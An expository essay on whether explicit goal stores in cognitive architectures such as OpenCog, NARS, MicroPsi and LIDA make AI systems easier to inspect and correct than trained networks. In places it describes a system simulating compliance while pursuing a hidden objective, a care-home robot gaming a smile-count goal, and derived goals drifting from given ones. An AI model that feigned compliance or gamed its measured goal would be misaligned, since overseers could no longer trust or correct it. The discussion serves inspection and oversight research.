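# Whether explicit goals make cognitive architectures easier to inspect than learned systems

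## Four architectures with explicit goals, and what inspecting a goal involves

A cognitive architecture is a general design for an intelligent program. It specifies what kinds of memory the program has, how it represents knowledge, and which procedures turn its perceptions into actions. Programmers can build many different agents on the same design. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that there are around three hundred architectures and examines 84 of them. Only a few openly aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle problems in many domains, including NARS, LIDA and CogPrime, the cognitive design behind OpenCog.

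A goal is explicit when the system stores it as a distinct item that its own processes read and use, such as a database entry or a number attached to a need. Designers of architectures with explicit goals argue that people can audit and correct them more easily than a neural network, in which nobody wrote the goal down. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, want motivation to exist as "inspectable control structure, not only as text the system can generate about itself". How much this helps an inspector depends on how the stored goal leads to an action.

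How to inspect a goal also depends on where it came from. Designers or users supply given goals, and the system produces derived goals from another goal and a belief about how to reach it. For example, a household robot with the given goal of a clean kitchen may derive the goal of holding the sponge if it believes that wiping the counter takes one. An inspector who reads only what people typed in will miss that derived goal.

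### The four architectures

Ben Goertzel and his colleagues released OpenCog as open-source software in 2008, using large parts of an earlier program, the Novamente Cognition Engine. Its core is the AtomSpace, a database structured as a network. The nodes and links, called Atoms, hold facts, procedures and goals, and a goal is an Atom marked as one. Several programs read and rewrite this network. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws uncertain conclusions, an attention-allocation module divides limited computing time and memory among Atoms, and a program called MOSES evolves short procedures for a task. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system acts. Perception adds Atoms, reasoning and attention process them (sometimes without a particular goal), and reasoning then selects or assembles actions that seem likely to achieve the system's goals in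 the current situation. Other components translate the chosen Atoms into motor signals or other output. Programmers can supply the top-level goals, but the system may also form its own, and the 2023 paper favors a mixture of the two. A top-level goal that the system formed would have no human author and no parent goal, so it would be neither given nor derived in the sense above.

Much of OpenCog existed as working code, but a good deal of that code is no longer maintained. OpenCog's project page describes the AtomSpace as active, stable and supported as of 2025. It lists PLN, the attention code and the original MOSES as "fossils", experiments that taught the developers something but "turned out to be unworkable". SingularityNET, Goertzel's present organization, is developing a successor called Hyperon, a rewrite with its own programming language. *ELI5*, an explainer in Mindplex, a magazine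 that SingularityNET spun off, quotes the Hyperon white paper as making goals "first-class citizens in a shared knowledge metagraph", with the same standing as facts and procedures. In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues called their Hyperon systems "pre-alpha" and conceded that they lacked many abilities of a one-year-old child, so their statements about how Hyperon will manage goals mostly describe a design.

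Pei Wang, who also worked on Novamente, designed NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) on the assumption that an intelligent system must adapt with insufficient knowledge and computing resources. *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) divides the system into a logic part, with a formal language and rules of inference, and a control part, with a memory and a mechanism for choosing what to process next. Each input is a task, which may be a piece of knowledge to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. At each step the control part picks a concept, a task and a belief according to their priorities, and the logic part combines the task with the belief. Forward inference produces new beliefs, while backward inference produces new questions and goals. For example, from the goal of having a door open and the belief that pressing the handle opens it, the system derives the goal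 of pressing the handle, and may then do so if it can carry out that operation directly. Every goal has a desire value, a pair of numbers for how far the evidence supports the claim that the system should want it. NARS has many working versions, including the open-source OpenNARS, though some implement only part of the design. Wang says that current work is on the control mechanism and the input and output channels, and that self-control is among the topics still under consideration.

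Joscha Bach built MicroPsi at the Humboldt University of Berlin and the University of Osnabrück, basing it on a theory of human action by the Bamberg psychologist Dietrich Dörner. The agent has a small set of built-in needs. Some are bodily, such as food and freedom from damage, one is social, and two are cognitive (certainty and competence). A drive level measures how far each need is from being satisfied, and a gap between the target and the current value produces an urge. On each pass, the agent updates its picture of the situation, weighs the strength of each urge against the chance of satisfying it, and lets one motive dominate. It then tries a routine that has worked before. If that fails, it tries a plan, and if that fails too, it explores. The agent learns its goals in the ordinary sense, which *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes as the situations and actions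 that have satisfied or frustrated the urges in the past. Because these goals are learned, an inspector who sees a high drive level for food can tell that the agent lacks food, but can infer little about where it will look for it.

Bach and his collaborators wrote the first MicroPsi in Java between 2003 and 2009, using it for simulated agents and some robot control, and later wrote a second version in Python. Researchers have tested the theory's account of emotion in simulations, but many of its numerical settings are engineering choices with little experimental support. OpenCog includes OpenPsi, a simple implementation of the same theory, which one doctoral project tried out on virtual agents in a 3D world. Mikeda and Goertzel now propose adapting it for chat agents, which would regulate competence, affiliation or legitimacy instead of hunger. They describe their proposal as a partly formalized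 synthesis, not a complete implemented system.

Stan Franklin and colleagues at the University of Memphis developed LIDA (Learning Intelligent Decision Agent) from IDA, a program they wrote for the US Navy to match sailors at the end of a tour of duty with new posts. Former Navy staff who had done that job tested IDA, and the Navy accepted it. LIDA is intended more broadly as a model of how minds work. It follows Bernard Baars's Global Workspace Theory, in which mental contents compete for attention and the winner becomes available to the whole system. LIDA runs in cycles of about a tenth of a second. In each cycle, input cues memories, and together they form a model of the current situation. Small programs called attention codelets each put forward a portion of that model, and the winning portion goes to all the memory modules. Procedural memory responds with action schemes that fit the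 situation, and one of these is selected as the next action. Feelings and emotions, rather than built-in drives, provide the motivation. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, however, this motivational system is at present part of LIDA's conceptual model but not its implemented one, so someone inspecting a LIDA agent's code might not find the feelings that the theory describes.

That gap is common in the field. Kotseruba and Tsotsos warn that agents built on an architecture often have only some of the abilities its theory claims. They could not tell from many publications whether an ability came from the architecture or from code written for a single application. A claim that OpenCog's or LIDA's goals are open to inspection therefore needs to be backed by a particular running program, because a goal store that was designed but never built can't be inspected.

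### Learned systems

A learned system is one whose behavior comes mainly from trained neural-network weights. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in large amounts of text, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. They usually then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to give the kinds of answers they want. A deep reinforcement-learning agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts its weights to favor actions that led to higher rewards.

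Neither procedure requires any component to hold a goal, let alone be labeled "goal". Reinforcement learning uses a readable formula for the reward, but that formula is part of the training program, and the finished network need not contain a copy. The network may still contain something that works like a goal, but an inspector has to infer it from the network's internal activity, any reasoning it writes out, and its behavior.

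Mikeda and Goertzel, who favor explicit designs, write that most conversational agents run on language models without any explicit motivational architecture, and that any motivation these agents have is implicit in prompts or fine-tuning. This is a fair description, but prompts and fine-tuning differ a good deal. A prompt that asks an agent to book a train for Tuesday is plain text, and anyone with access to it can read the request. How the network uses that text stays hidden, as does what fine-tuning added to the network. Mikeda and Goertzel also find fault with recent programs that put more structure around a language model. In one of these, D2A, the agent has desires of its own, but they are pieces of text in a prompt, and Mikeda and Goertzel want lasting numerical states that rise and fall with events.

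Many programs combine the two approaches. Mikeda and Goertzel's design uses a language model to help suggest possible actions, and the Hyperon team expects to use language models in several roles. A program can have a fully legible goal store and still use a learned network a few steps later in its processing.

### Four questions about a stored goal

The word "inspectable" runs together several properties that can come apart. It helps to ask four questions.

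- Is the goal readable? Can a person find it in the system and say correctly what it stands for?
- What is its causal role? How does behavior differ when someone changes the goal and nothing else?
- What is the coverage? How large a share of the influences on behavior do the readable goals account for?
- Is the goal correctable? Can a person change it and get the intended change in behavior, and does that change last?

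An ordinary wall thermostat set to 20 degrees does well on all four. The number is visible on the dial. If someone turns it to 22 and changes nothing else, the heating runs longer. The setting and the room temperature together explain nearly everything the device does, and the new setting stays where the owner put it. If the wire behind the dial breaks, the 20 is still readable but no longer affects the heating. If the wiring is sound but a weekly program restores 20 degrees every morning at six, the dial works, but the owner cannot use it to make a lasting correction. Reading the dial correctly also takes some knowledge of the device. If the sensor is in the hallway, "20" refers to the hallway temperature, and someone who thinks it refers to the bedroom has misread the goal.

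Inspection can fail in more ways with a household robot. Suppose the robot stores two goals, clean floors and quiet after nine in the evening. Over several months it has also learned to start the vacuum whenever the camera detects crumbs, without consulting the goals. The owner deletes the goal of clean floors, and the robot keeps vacuuming. The goal was readable, but it played no causal role in this behavior.

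The same robot keeps away from the stairs because of a reflex in its motor code, and it cleans the living room most often because its charger is there. Neither influence appears among its goals, so coverage can be low even when each stored goal affects behavior. Correction can also fail for a goal that is readable and affects behavior. The owner might change "after nine" to "after seven", and the robot complies that evening but then derives the old hour again from a belief about the children's bedtime.

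A person can also correct a system without reading any goal in it. If a robot with no goal store vacuums at night, its manufacturer might retrain it until it stops. The fix may last, although nobody can identify what changed.

Coverage is the hardest of the four to establish. A developer can test the causal role of each goal by experiment, but establishing coverage requires an inventory of everything else that drives the system's behavior, which the goal store does not contain. The designers do not claim that the goal store is complete. Goertzel and colleagues intend Hyperon to pursue both goals that it represents explicitly and goals that arise implicitly from its self-organizing activity. Mikeda and Goertzel raise a more troubling case, in which a system with explicit motivation learns to simulate compliance while it optimizes a latent objective. They propose keeping records at several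 levels open to audit, including internal states, actions and confidence estimates. These give an inspector more to examine, but a latent objective has no label, so the records help only to the extent that it leaves traces in them.

### What a developer can inspect and what a user gets told

A developer with full access can stop the program, open the goal store, alter one value, run the program again from the same starting point and compare the results. A user normally gets a sentence, such as "I vacuumed because there were crumbs on the floor." The program may have composed that sentence from a record of the decision, or it may have a component that writes plausible reasons afterward. The user cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

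A worked example in Mikeda and Goertzel's paper could allow both kinds of access. A distressed student opens a session with a meditation companion program. The program's estimates of the needs for nurturing, affinity and competence rise. It uses these estimates to compute settings for its style of processing, including arousal and focus, and names the resulting pattern "concern". Before producing any text, it scores a list of possible actions and chooses to empathize first and then guide the student's breathing. A developer could see all of these values in the log, but a student who asked why the program responded as it did might be told only that it was concerned.

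Mikeda and Goertzel write that such feelings prepare the decision. Yet their formulas for interpreting the situation, generating possible actions, and blending fast and slow choices take the needs and the style settings as inputs, but not the feeling. If a program followed those formulas as written, deleting only the word "concern" would not change the action.

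## What the stored goals show, and what their designers claim for them

A developer who paused a running OpenCog or NARS program and opened its memory would find items that look like entries in a list of goals. In MicroPsi, the developer would find a set of levels, like gauges on a dashboard. In LIDA, there may be nothing called a goal.

### A goal atom in OpenCog

In OpenCog, the developer finds an Atom marked as a goal, perhaps named "please people". Each Atom has two sets of numbers. The first is a truth value, made up of a strength and a confidence. For a goal, the strength is the program's current estimate of how fully the goal is satisfied, and the confidence reflects how much evidence supports that estimate. The second set consists of short-term importance, which affects how much processing the Atom gets now, and long-term importance, which affects whether the program keeps it in memory.

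A goal with a strength of 0.85, a confidence of 0.6 and a low short-term importance is therefore mostly satisfied, on moderate evidence, and is getting little processing. A newcomer could misread the 0.85 as how much priority the program gives to pleasing people. The developer also needs to follow the Atom's links to find the condition that the program evaluates to calculate the strength.

### Desire values in NARS

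NARS attaches a similar pair of numbers to a goal, but its pair does measure desire. Wang's lecture notes *Goal and Operation* define a goal as an event the system desires to realize. An event is a statement whose truth depends on time, such as "the door is open". Wang expects the system's goals to conflict and change because knowledge and time are always short, so the system needs degrees of desire.

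In NARS, the desire value of an event is the extent to which it implies a "virtual" desired event, which stands for the system's goals as a whole. The desire value of an open door, for example, is how well the evidence supports the statement "if the door is open, the desired event happens". Because this measures the truth of a statement, NARS can use the same arithmetic for desires as for beliefs.

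The arithmetic starts from amounts of evidence. If w is all the evidence about a statement, and w⁺ is the part that supports it, then:

- frequency: f = w⁺ / w
- confidence: c = w / (w + k)
- expectation: e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5

The constant k is usually 1, so confidence is the present evidence divided by what the total would be after one more unit arrived. It therefore approaches 1 but never reaches it. Expectation combines frequency and confidence into a single number for comparing events. This number is the frequency shifted toward 0.5, with a larger shift when there is less evidence.

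| Supporting evidence | All evidence | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.700 |
| 75 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.748 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.300 |

A single favorable observation gives almost the same expectation as 75 favorable observations out of 100. One more unfavorable observation would reduce the first expectation to 0.5 but barely change the second. An inspector therefore needs to see the frequency and confidence, because the expectation alone doesn't show how easily new evidence might change it.

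A goal's frequency and confidence don't show where its evidence came from. Suppose a user enters the goal of having the window open with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, which corresponds to nine units of evidence when k is 1. The system then derives one unit of evidence against the goal, perhaps from a belief about rain. NARS pools evidence from separate sources in a step called revision. Nine of the ten units now support the goal, so its frequency is 0.90 and its confidence is 0.91. An inspector who sees only those two numbers can't tell that a person asked for the window to be open and that the evidence against it came from the system's own reasoning.

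According to Wang's notes, every event has a desire value, including events that the system is not trying to bring about. A decision rule checks the desire value along with other factors before the system decides whether to pursue the event. A list of all the events with high desire values would be longer than a list of what the system is doing.

The other complication is the system's mood, an overall satisfaction level that Wang describes as accumulating from recent tasks. Each time the system uses a concept, it adjusts that concept's desire value according to this level. The desire value for an open window might rise because unrelated tasks had gone well, in which case an inspector looking for a reason to do with windows would not find one.

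### Drive levels in MicroPsi

A simplified diagram of MicroPsi in slides by Bach (2015) has separate boxes for the agent's body parameters, the sensors for urges, the motivation process and the execution of behavior. A developer who pauses the agent might see an energy level of 0.3 against a target of 1.0, an undamaged body, a middling value for certainty, and "find food" as the current motive. The developer might also see settings such as the selection threshold, which affects how easily another motive takes over.

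The energy level is about as easy to interpret as a stored goal could be. The developer can watch it fall as the agent moves and rise when the agent eats, and would soon work out what it measured even without the name. Competence is harder to interpret because it doesn't measure a supply of something like fuel. Its value depends on what the programmer chose to count as success and failure, and a reader can infer very little about that choice from the word "competence".

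### Feelings and schemes in LIDA

*Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents* (McCall, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) describes how LIDA's feeling-based motivation is spread over mechanisms that work on different time scales, from rapid alarms to deliberation and planning, so an inspector can't look in one place to find out what the agent is pursuing.

Franklin, Madl and colleagues, in *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial*, describe the formats. A feeling such as thirst is a node in the long-term memory that LIDA uses for recognition. The node has a number for its past usefulness and another for its relevance to the current situation. What the agent knows how to do is in a separate memory, as schemes. A scheme has four parts:

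- a context, such as a glass of water within reach
- an action, such as drinking from it
- a result, such as no longer being thirsty
- a base-level activation, a number intended to measure how likely the action is to produce the result in that context.

When the contents of attention match a scheme, LIDA copies the scheme and enters the copy in a competition to be the next action. The copy's starting strength depends on how active the attended contents are, the scheme's base-level activation, how well the context fits, and how close the result comes to any of the agent's goals.

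LIDA does have a more familiar kind of goal, which results from deliberate decisions. In the tutorial's example, a thirsty agent considers having a beer. A timer starts, and if no objection arises before it runs out, the option becomes a goal. An objection ("it's too early") stops the timer, and a supporting thought can restart it. Once the agent has a goal, LIDA creates a small program that watches for anything that would help reach it. A developer who paused the agent while the timer was running would find an option under consideration but no goal yet.

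Most actions skip this procedure. A thirsty agent that simply reaches for the glass acts on the feeling and the matching scheme. The tutorial's implementation table lists the memory for schemes and the selection of actions as complete, but deliberate decision making, emotions, appraisal and alarms as not yet implemented. A developer could read the schemes and their activation numbers in the agents that existed then, but those agents lacked the procedure that turns an option into a goal.

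### The case for inspectability

Even so, this is far more than a developer gets by opening a file of neural-network weights. That difference gives designers a strong case, partly because it makes faults easier to find. Suppose a household robot vacuums a child's bedroom at eleven at night. If the robot has separate components for perception, goals, planning and movement, a reviewer can check in turn whether the clock was right, whether the goal of quiet after nine was still in the store, and whether the planner considered it. If the clock was two hours slow, the manufacturer can fix it, leave everything else alone, and rerun the same evening to see whether the problem has gone. In a single trained network, the fault may not lie in any one part, and retraining to stop the behavior may change others as well.

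Bickley and Torgler (2023), in *Cognitive architectures for artificial intelligence ethics*, extend this argument from faults to responsibility. They point out that an architecture has separate subsystems for functions such as setting values and goals, planning, deliberation and action. If people know which subsystem failed, they can assign credit and blame more precisely.

Bickley and Torgler also think that an explanation of an AI system should go beyond the steps it took, to the machine's equivalents of motivations, attitudes and values. A customer or a judge can argue with a description such as "it put speed above quiet". Bickley and Torgler add that architectures can support "why" questions and comparisons with what the system might have done instead. Rerunning a program with one goal changed is one such comparison.

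People can dispute rules in the same way. In *Enabling High-Level Machine Reasoning with Cognitive Neuro-Symbolic Systems*, Oltramari (2023) proposes connecting ACT-R, a long-established architecture for modeling human thought, to neural networks and stores of written facts. ACT-R acts by following condition-action rules. Oltramari's example rule is for a program that helps a mechanic with a car that has power but won't start: if the engine holds compression well and the fuel system works correctly, check the spark plugs. A mechanic with no training in computer science could judge whether that is good advice. A company could have experts review such rules before anyone used the program.

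The argument also appears in AI safety research. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways the study of brains and minds might make AI safer. It lists better cognitive architectures among the proposals that could help with assurance, the ability to verify that a system works as intended. However, the architectures it describes combine large trained models with scaled-up Bayesian models of human thought, which use probability to update beliefs. These differ considerably from OpenCog and NARS, so support for the general idea does not automatically extend to either.

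### Arguments and tests

These are mostly arguments and plans. Bickley and Torgler "argue for" using cognitive architectures, Oltramari describes a blueprint, and Mineault and colleagues call many of the proposals they review embryonic.

Researchers have tested cognitive architectures, but usually not for how easy they are to inspect. Oltramari cites work in which ACT-R reproduced human behavior in driving, flying an aircraft and watching a computer network for attacks. Franklin and colleagues describe a LIDA agent that pressed a key to show which side of a screen a target had appeared on. It took an average of 360 milliseconds when an earlier cue had appeared on the same side as the target and 380 when the cue had appeared on the other side, similar to the human results. Tests like these help show whether an architecture is a good model of people, but not whether someone who reads the agent's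 memory can predict its next action or find a fault in it.

Researchers could test directly how much explicit goals help by planting a wrong goal in some copies of an agent and asking reviewers to find the altered copies. One group would see the goal store, and another would see only the agent's behavior. A third group could look for an equivalent fault in a learned system that did the same job, using whatever inspection tools exist for such systems. The differences between the groups' results would be evidence of how much the explicit goals help, at least for that agent and that kind of fault.

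Checking components one at a time may also not be enough. Franklin and colleagues draw LIDA's modules with sharp boundaries but explain that the modules interact considerably in operation, with most processes running at the same time and responding to local conditions. They hope that more advanced agents will organize their own processing, which no LIDA agent did when they wrote, and they note that such systems are hard to understand piece by piece. Inspection by component should therefore work better on the simple agents that existed then than on the ones the designers hope to build.

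Mineault and colleagues place cognitive architectures at the level of what task a mind is solving, rather than the procedure it uses or the hardware it runs on. They warn that a description at any single level is unlikely to be enough for safety and may leave out crucial details. A goal store has the same limitation, since it can accurately describe what a robot is supposed to achieve without describing how the robot will do it.

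### McDermott's warning about names

All of these arguments assume that a person who reads a goal understands it correctly. Drew McDermott challenged that assumption in his 1976 paper "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes him as blaming a good deal of "simple-mindedness in AI programs" on names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" for pieces of code and data. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to prove, and may mislead other people and, most of all, himself. McDermott admitted to the same mistakes, as Ireson-Paine notes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a blog post named after the paper.

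*Truly Part of You*, an essay on Read the Sequences about what it takes for a program to have knowledge, describes McDermott's proposal to test programs by replacing their suggestive names with meaningless ones. Some programs of the time stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between a node called HAPPINESS and a node called STATE-OF-MIND. If the second node is renamed G1073, the program has stored the claim that happiness is a G1073, which looks much less impressive. The program works exactly as before, but the name no longer tells the reader what the node is meant to represent.

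A developer can test whether a goal's name affects behavior in the four architectures by changing the name. If someone renames the OpenCog goal "please people" as G1073 everywhere it occurs, the reasoning and attention code runs as before, so the name had no causal role. The same is true of a term in NARS or a need in MicroPsi. The name does affect behavior when a program passes it to a language model, for instance to ask for suggestions about what to do next. "G1073" would get different suggestions from "please people" because of what the model learned about pleasing people from its training text.

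LIDA's designers accepted McDermott's point. Franklin and colleagues write that the labels in their diagrams are for the reader's convenience and play no causal part in the model, where nodes get their meaning from their connections. This protects them from his criticism, but it also means a developer who opens LIDA's memory has to work out from the connections which node represents thirst.

Numbers can have misleading names too. LIDA's base-level activation for a scheme is supposed to measure how likely the action is to produce the result, but the tutorial's learning rule raises it when the result comes with good feelings overall and lowers it when the feelings are bad. Touching a hot stove reliably causes a burn, yet under this rule the scheme for touching it would end up with a low activation. A developer who read that activation as a likelihood would wrongly conclude that touching the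 stove seldom causes a burn.

McDermott's criticism also applies to learned systems. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* cites, among its recent examples, a remark by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, that the goal of the Go-playing program AlphaGo was to beat the best human players and not just mimic them. This may be a fair summary of what the developers wanted, but it doesn't establish whether anything inside the network corresponds to that goal.

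### A goal called "please people"

Suppose a robot in the lobby of a care home has the OpenCog goal "please people". Its programmer needed something a camera could measure, and chose the share of visible faces that a smile detector marks as smiling. If the detector marks six of ten visible faces as smiling, the goal has a strength of 0.6.

For weeks the label and the measurement agree. The robot brings tea, people smile, and the strength goes up. A reviewer who watches the robot and reads the label will think the label is accurate. Then someone hangs a poster of ten smiling faces in the lobby, and the detector counts sixteen smiles among twenty faces. The strength rises to 0.8, although nobody is any happier. If the robot can learn from this, it may find that standing in front of the poster satisfies its goal better than bringing tea. It also gains nothing by helping a resident who is too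 ill to smile, and it loses by staying with one who is crying. Anyone who describes the goal as "pleasing people" has misread it, so by the standard set out earlier, the goal was not readable from its label.

The designers can fairly reply that people can read the measured condition too. A reviewer who follows the link from the goal finds a short formula, the number of smiles divided by the number of faces. Anyone who knows what the programmer intended can see on the first day, before the poster goes up, that the formula doesn't capture it, and can propose a better measure, such as asking residents how they are.

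A reviewer could spot the same problem in a reinforcement-learning agent's reward formula, but the trained network may contain nothing that corresponds to that formula. The OpenCog robot evaluates the goal's condition every time it updates the goal, so the reviewer is reading something the running program uses.

The reply works less well further down the chain. "Smile" is a label on the output of a detector that is probably a trained neural network. The detector may count grimaces as smiles or miss smiles on older faces. Many architectures have a learned component at this point. Franklin and colleagues mention the use of deep learning to connect LIDA to a robot simulator, and Oltramari's plan puts neural networks between the environment and ACT-R's perception. The reviewer can't read the detector the way they can read the formula, but they can still test it on a few thousand photographs and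 count the mistakes. That is much easier than testing which goals a whole agent pursues, because a smile detector has a narrow job with right and wrong answers.

The memory's format may also change. According to the LIDA tutorial, structures of nodes and links are easy to display at moderate size, but slow to compare and awkward to combine with deep networks. The group therefore planned a version that represents them as long lists of numbers. A list of several thousand numbers is much harder for a person to interpret than links between nodes on a screen.

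### Meanings that change in NARS

The reply is also harder to apply to NARS, for a different reason. The robot's goal had one condition, in one place. On Wang's account, a term in NARS gets its meaning from its relations to other terms in the system's experience, and there may be hundreds of these relations, which change over time. Wang writes in his notes that the meaning of terms for events depends on time, and that the system learns even its concept of "self" the same way it learns other concepts.

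Suppose a NARS-based robot has the given goal "the kitchen is clean". In January, its beliefs connect a clean kitchen with wiped counters, washed dishes and a swept floor. Over the next few months, its owners praise it mostly when the dishes are out of sight, since that is what they notice when they come home. The system gathers a lot of evidence that a kitchen with no visible dishes is clean, and little about the counters. By June, it puts dirty dishes in the cupboard. Nobody has edited the goal, and a reviewer who compared the January and June copies of that entry alone would find the same words and perhaps the same desire value.

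The beliefs that changed are also in memory, each with a frequency and confidence, so a reviewer could in principle find the one about visible dishes and see how strong it had become. That takes more work than following one link to one formula, because the reviewer has to decide which of the many beliefs about kitchens affect what the robot does, and check again as the robot keeps learning.

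## How the goals a system derives depart from those it was given

Suppose a gardener gives a NARS-based robot one goal, to keep tomato plants healthy. No single action achieves that, so the robot has to derive other goals, such as keeping the soil moist, from its beliefs about plants. If those beliefs change, the derived goals can change too, even when the gardener's goal stays the same.

### How NARS derives a goal

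When the robot derives the goal of moist soil, NARS uses it to adjust the desire value of "the soil is moist", which also reflects evidence from the system's other goals. NARS pursues only events with high enough desire values, so the robot doesn't start watering as soon as it derives the goal. Wang's chapter *The self-organization of goals* explains that a system that acted on every derived goal immediately might find afterward that it had spoiled a more important one.

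Wang (2012), in a draft of his book *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, gives the test as p(d − 0.5) > t. Here d is the expectation of the desire value, a single number that combines frequency and confidence, and p is the expectation of the belief that the system can bring the event about. Raising the threshold setting t makes the system more cautious.

Suppose the gardener enters her goal with a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9. The robot believes that moist soil leads to healthy plants, and that a full rain barrel leads to moist soil. Both beliefs have a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9. In plain deduction, the rule for chaining one "leads to" statement to another, the numbers combine like this:

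- frequency: f = f₁f₂
- confidence: c = f₁f₂c₁c₂

| Event | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy plants (given) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Moist soil (derived) | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Full rain barrel (derived from moist soil) | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.66 |

If p is 0.9 for both derived events and t is 0.2, moist soil passes the test with a score of 0.26 and the full barrel fails with 0.15. The robot waters the bed from the kitchen tap and leaves the barrel alone.

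The desire weakens at each step because the calculation multiplies it by numbers below 1. It can also grow again, because NARS pools the desire values that an event receives from different goals. If a clean path and a full birdbath each gave the barrel as much support as the tomatoes do, from separate evidence, the barrel's expectation would rise to 0.74. The robot would then fill the barrel for reasons that can't be traced to any single goal it was given.

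These figures assume that NARS uses plain deduction, which it may not. *NAL Specification*, which sets out the system's logic, says the system calculates a derived goal's desire value from the parent goal's desire value and the belief. Since a desire value is the truth value of an "if ... then" statement, this calculation has the form of a deduction, but the rule doesn't name a function for it. The documentation of the OpenNARS code, *Class TruthFunctions*, lists four functions "specially designed for desire value", but gives no formulas for them and marks each one "To be refined".

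The choice of function can change what the robot does. One published version of the code includes a function for desires that multiplies the two frequencies and the two confidences. This function gives expectations of 0.82 for moist soil and 0.73 for the barrel. The barrel then scores just over 0.2, so the robot fills it. To predict this, an inspector would need to know the robot's goals, its beliefs and which formula its version of the code uses.

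### Two robots with the same given goal

Now suppose the gardener buys two copies of the robot for two beds and gives both the same goal with the same numbers. Both hold the belief, with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8, that a weeded bed leads to healthy plants. Each has time for only one job in the morning, and when goals conflict, NARS pursues the one with the higher desire value.

The copies differ in one belief, that moist soil leads to healthy plants. Its frequency is still 0.9 in the first bed but 0.8 in the second, where the soil is heavier and watering has helped a little less often. The confidence is 0.9 in both.

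| Expectation under plain deduction | Moist soil | Weeded bed |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Second copy | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The first robot waters and the second one weeds. Each robot's belief about watering rests on nine units of evidence, of which 8.1 are favorable in the first bed and 7.2 in the second, a difference of less than one observation's worth. Both robots were given the same goals, so someone who compared only those goals would find no difference between them.

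Some beliefs behind derived goals rest on much less evidence. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) describes induction, which generalizes from observed cases, as a "weak" form of inference. With the usual settings, the confidence of a single inductive conclusion can't exceed 0.5. Suppose the robot once saw the plants recover after a neighbor played the radio, and concluded with a confidence just under 0.5 that the radio leads to healthy plants. The desire for the radio to be on could then have an expectation of about 0.72.

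The radio's value is higher than the full barrel's 0.66, even though two beliefs with nine units of evidence each support the barrel. The radio is one step from the given goal, while the barrel is two steps away. A single contrary observation would lower the radio's value to 0.5, so the robot would probably not pursue it for long, but an inspector who looked before that observation might find the radio near the top of the list.

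### Goal alienation

A system can also keep pursuing a derived goal for its own sake, whether or not it still serves the original goal. Wang calls this goal alienation. The robot began filling the rain barrel to keep the tomatoes healthy, but it goes on filling it after the gardener pulls up the plants in October, until a frost cracks the barrel.

Wang traces the idea to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 described the "functional autonomy" of human motives. *The self-organization of goals* applies it to any intelligent system. NARS processes a derived goal independently, in the same way as its parent, and doesn't permanently maintain the link between them. In an ordinary computer program, by contrast, a subroutine runs only as part of the routine that called it and stops when that routine ends.

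Wang gives two reasons for this design. Remembering every link and consulting it whenever the system works on a goal would take too much of the system's limited time and memory. Keeping a derived goal after its parent has gone can also be useful, since other goals may need it or the parent may come back. The gardener may well plant tomatoes again in May, when a full barrel would be useful, and the robot cannot be certain in October whether the barrel is still worth filling.

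He uses this to criticize the idea that designers can make an AI system safe by choosing the right "super goals", such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to harm a human being. Even if every other goal is derived from benign ones, the results may be harmful. A system with goal A may derive goal B because it believes that B leads to A, when achieving B actually makes A impossible. The garden robot's given goal was harmless and its belief about watering was usually right, but it might still keep the soil so wet that the roots rot.

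This argument combines two problems that need different remedies. The roots rotted because of a mistaken belief, which could mislead any planner, even one that remembered why it was watering. The barrel cracked because the system had lost the link to the tomatoes, and whether to keep such links is a design choice. Wang's point about the resources needed is a good reason not to keep every link. But a designer could still keep the links for a few important goals and have the system drop a derived goal when the parent goal is dropped, which would have prevented the cracked barrel but not the rotting roots.

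Wang considers a stricter remedy, in which the system derives only goals that it can prove consistent with the given ones. He accepts that designers could build such a system, but thinks it would have no intelligence and would do only what people literally asked, like an ordinary computer. A designer might compromise by requiring proof only for dangerous steps, such as opening a gas valve, but a proof about a real garden would still depend on beliefs about soil, pipes and weather that may be wrong.

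Wang also thinks goal alienation does a lot of good. People took up many activities, such as art, music and games, as means to something else and now enjoy them for their own sake. High achievers in science or sport often take pleasure in the work itself rather than the money or fame it brings. Wang concludes that to ban goal alienation "means to ban intelligence". In his course notes, *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, he calls it inevitable for a system with limited knowledge and resources.

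The human examples make a convincing case that alienated goals can be valuable, but not that every intelligent system must have them to the same degree. A person who plays chess for fun would lose something if she could only play to earn money, but a garden robot would lose little by forgetting about the barrel each autumn.

### Wang's reply on control

Wang denies that this means AI will get out of control. An alienated goal still comes from a parent goal and a belief, and the system gets its beliefs from experience. People can therefore influence its later goals by shaping its experience as well as by choosing its first goals. For example, the gardener could let the robot practice on a few overwatered plants before trusting it with the whole bed.

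This is a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody could influence such a system, but training gives much less precise control than setting a goal does. In the two-bed example, a difference of less than one observation changed what a robot did. A trainer can't arrange a robot's experience that finely, and the robot goes on learning after the training ends. An inspector also has to check the beliefs that will produce the system's next goals, as well as the goals it was given.

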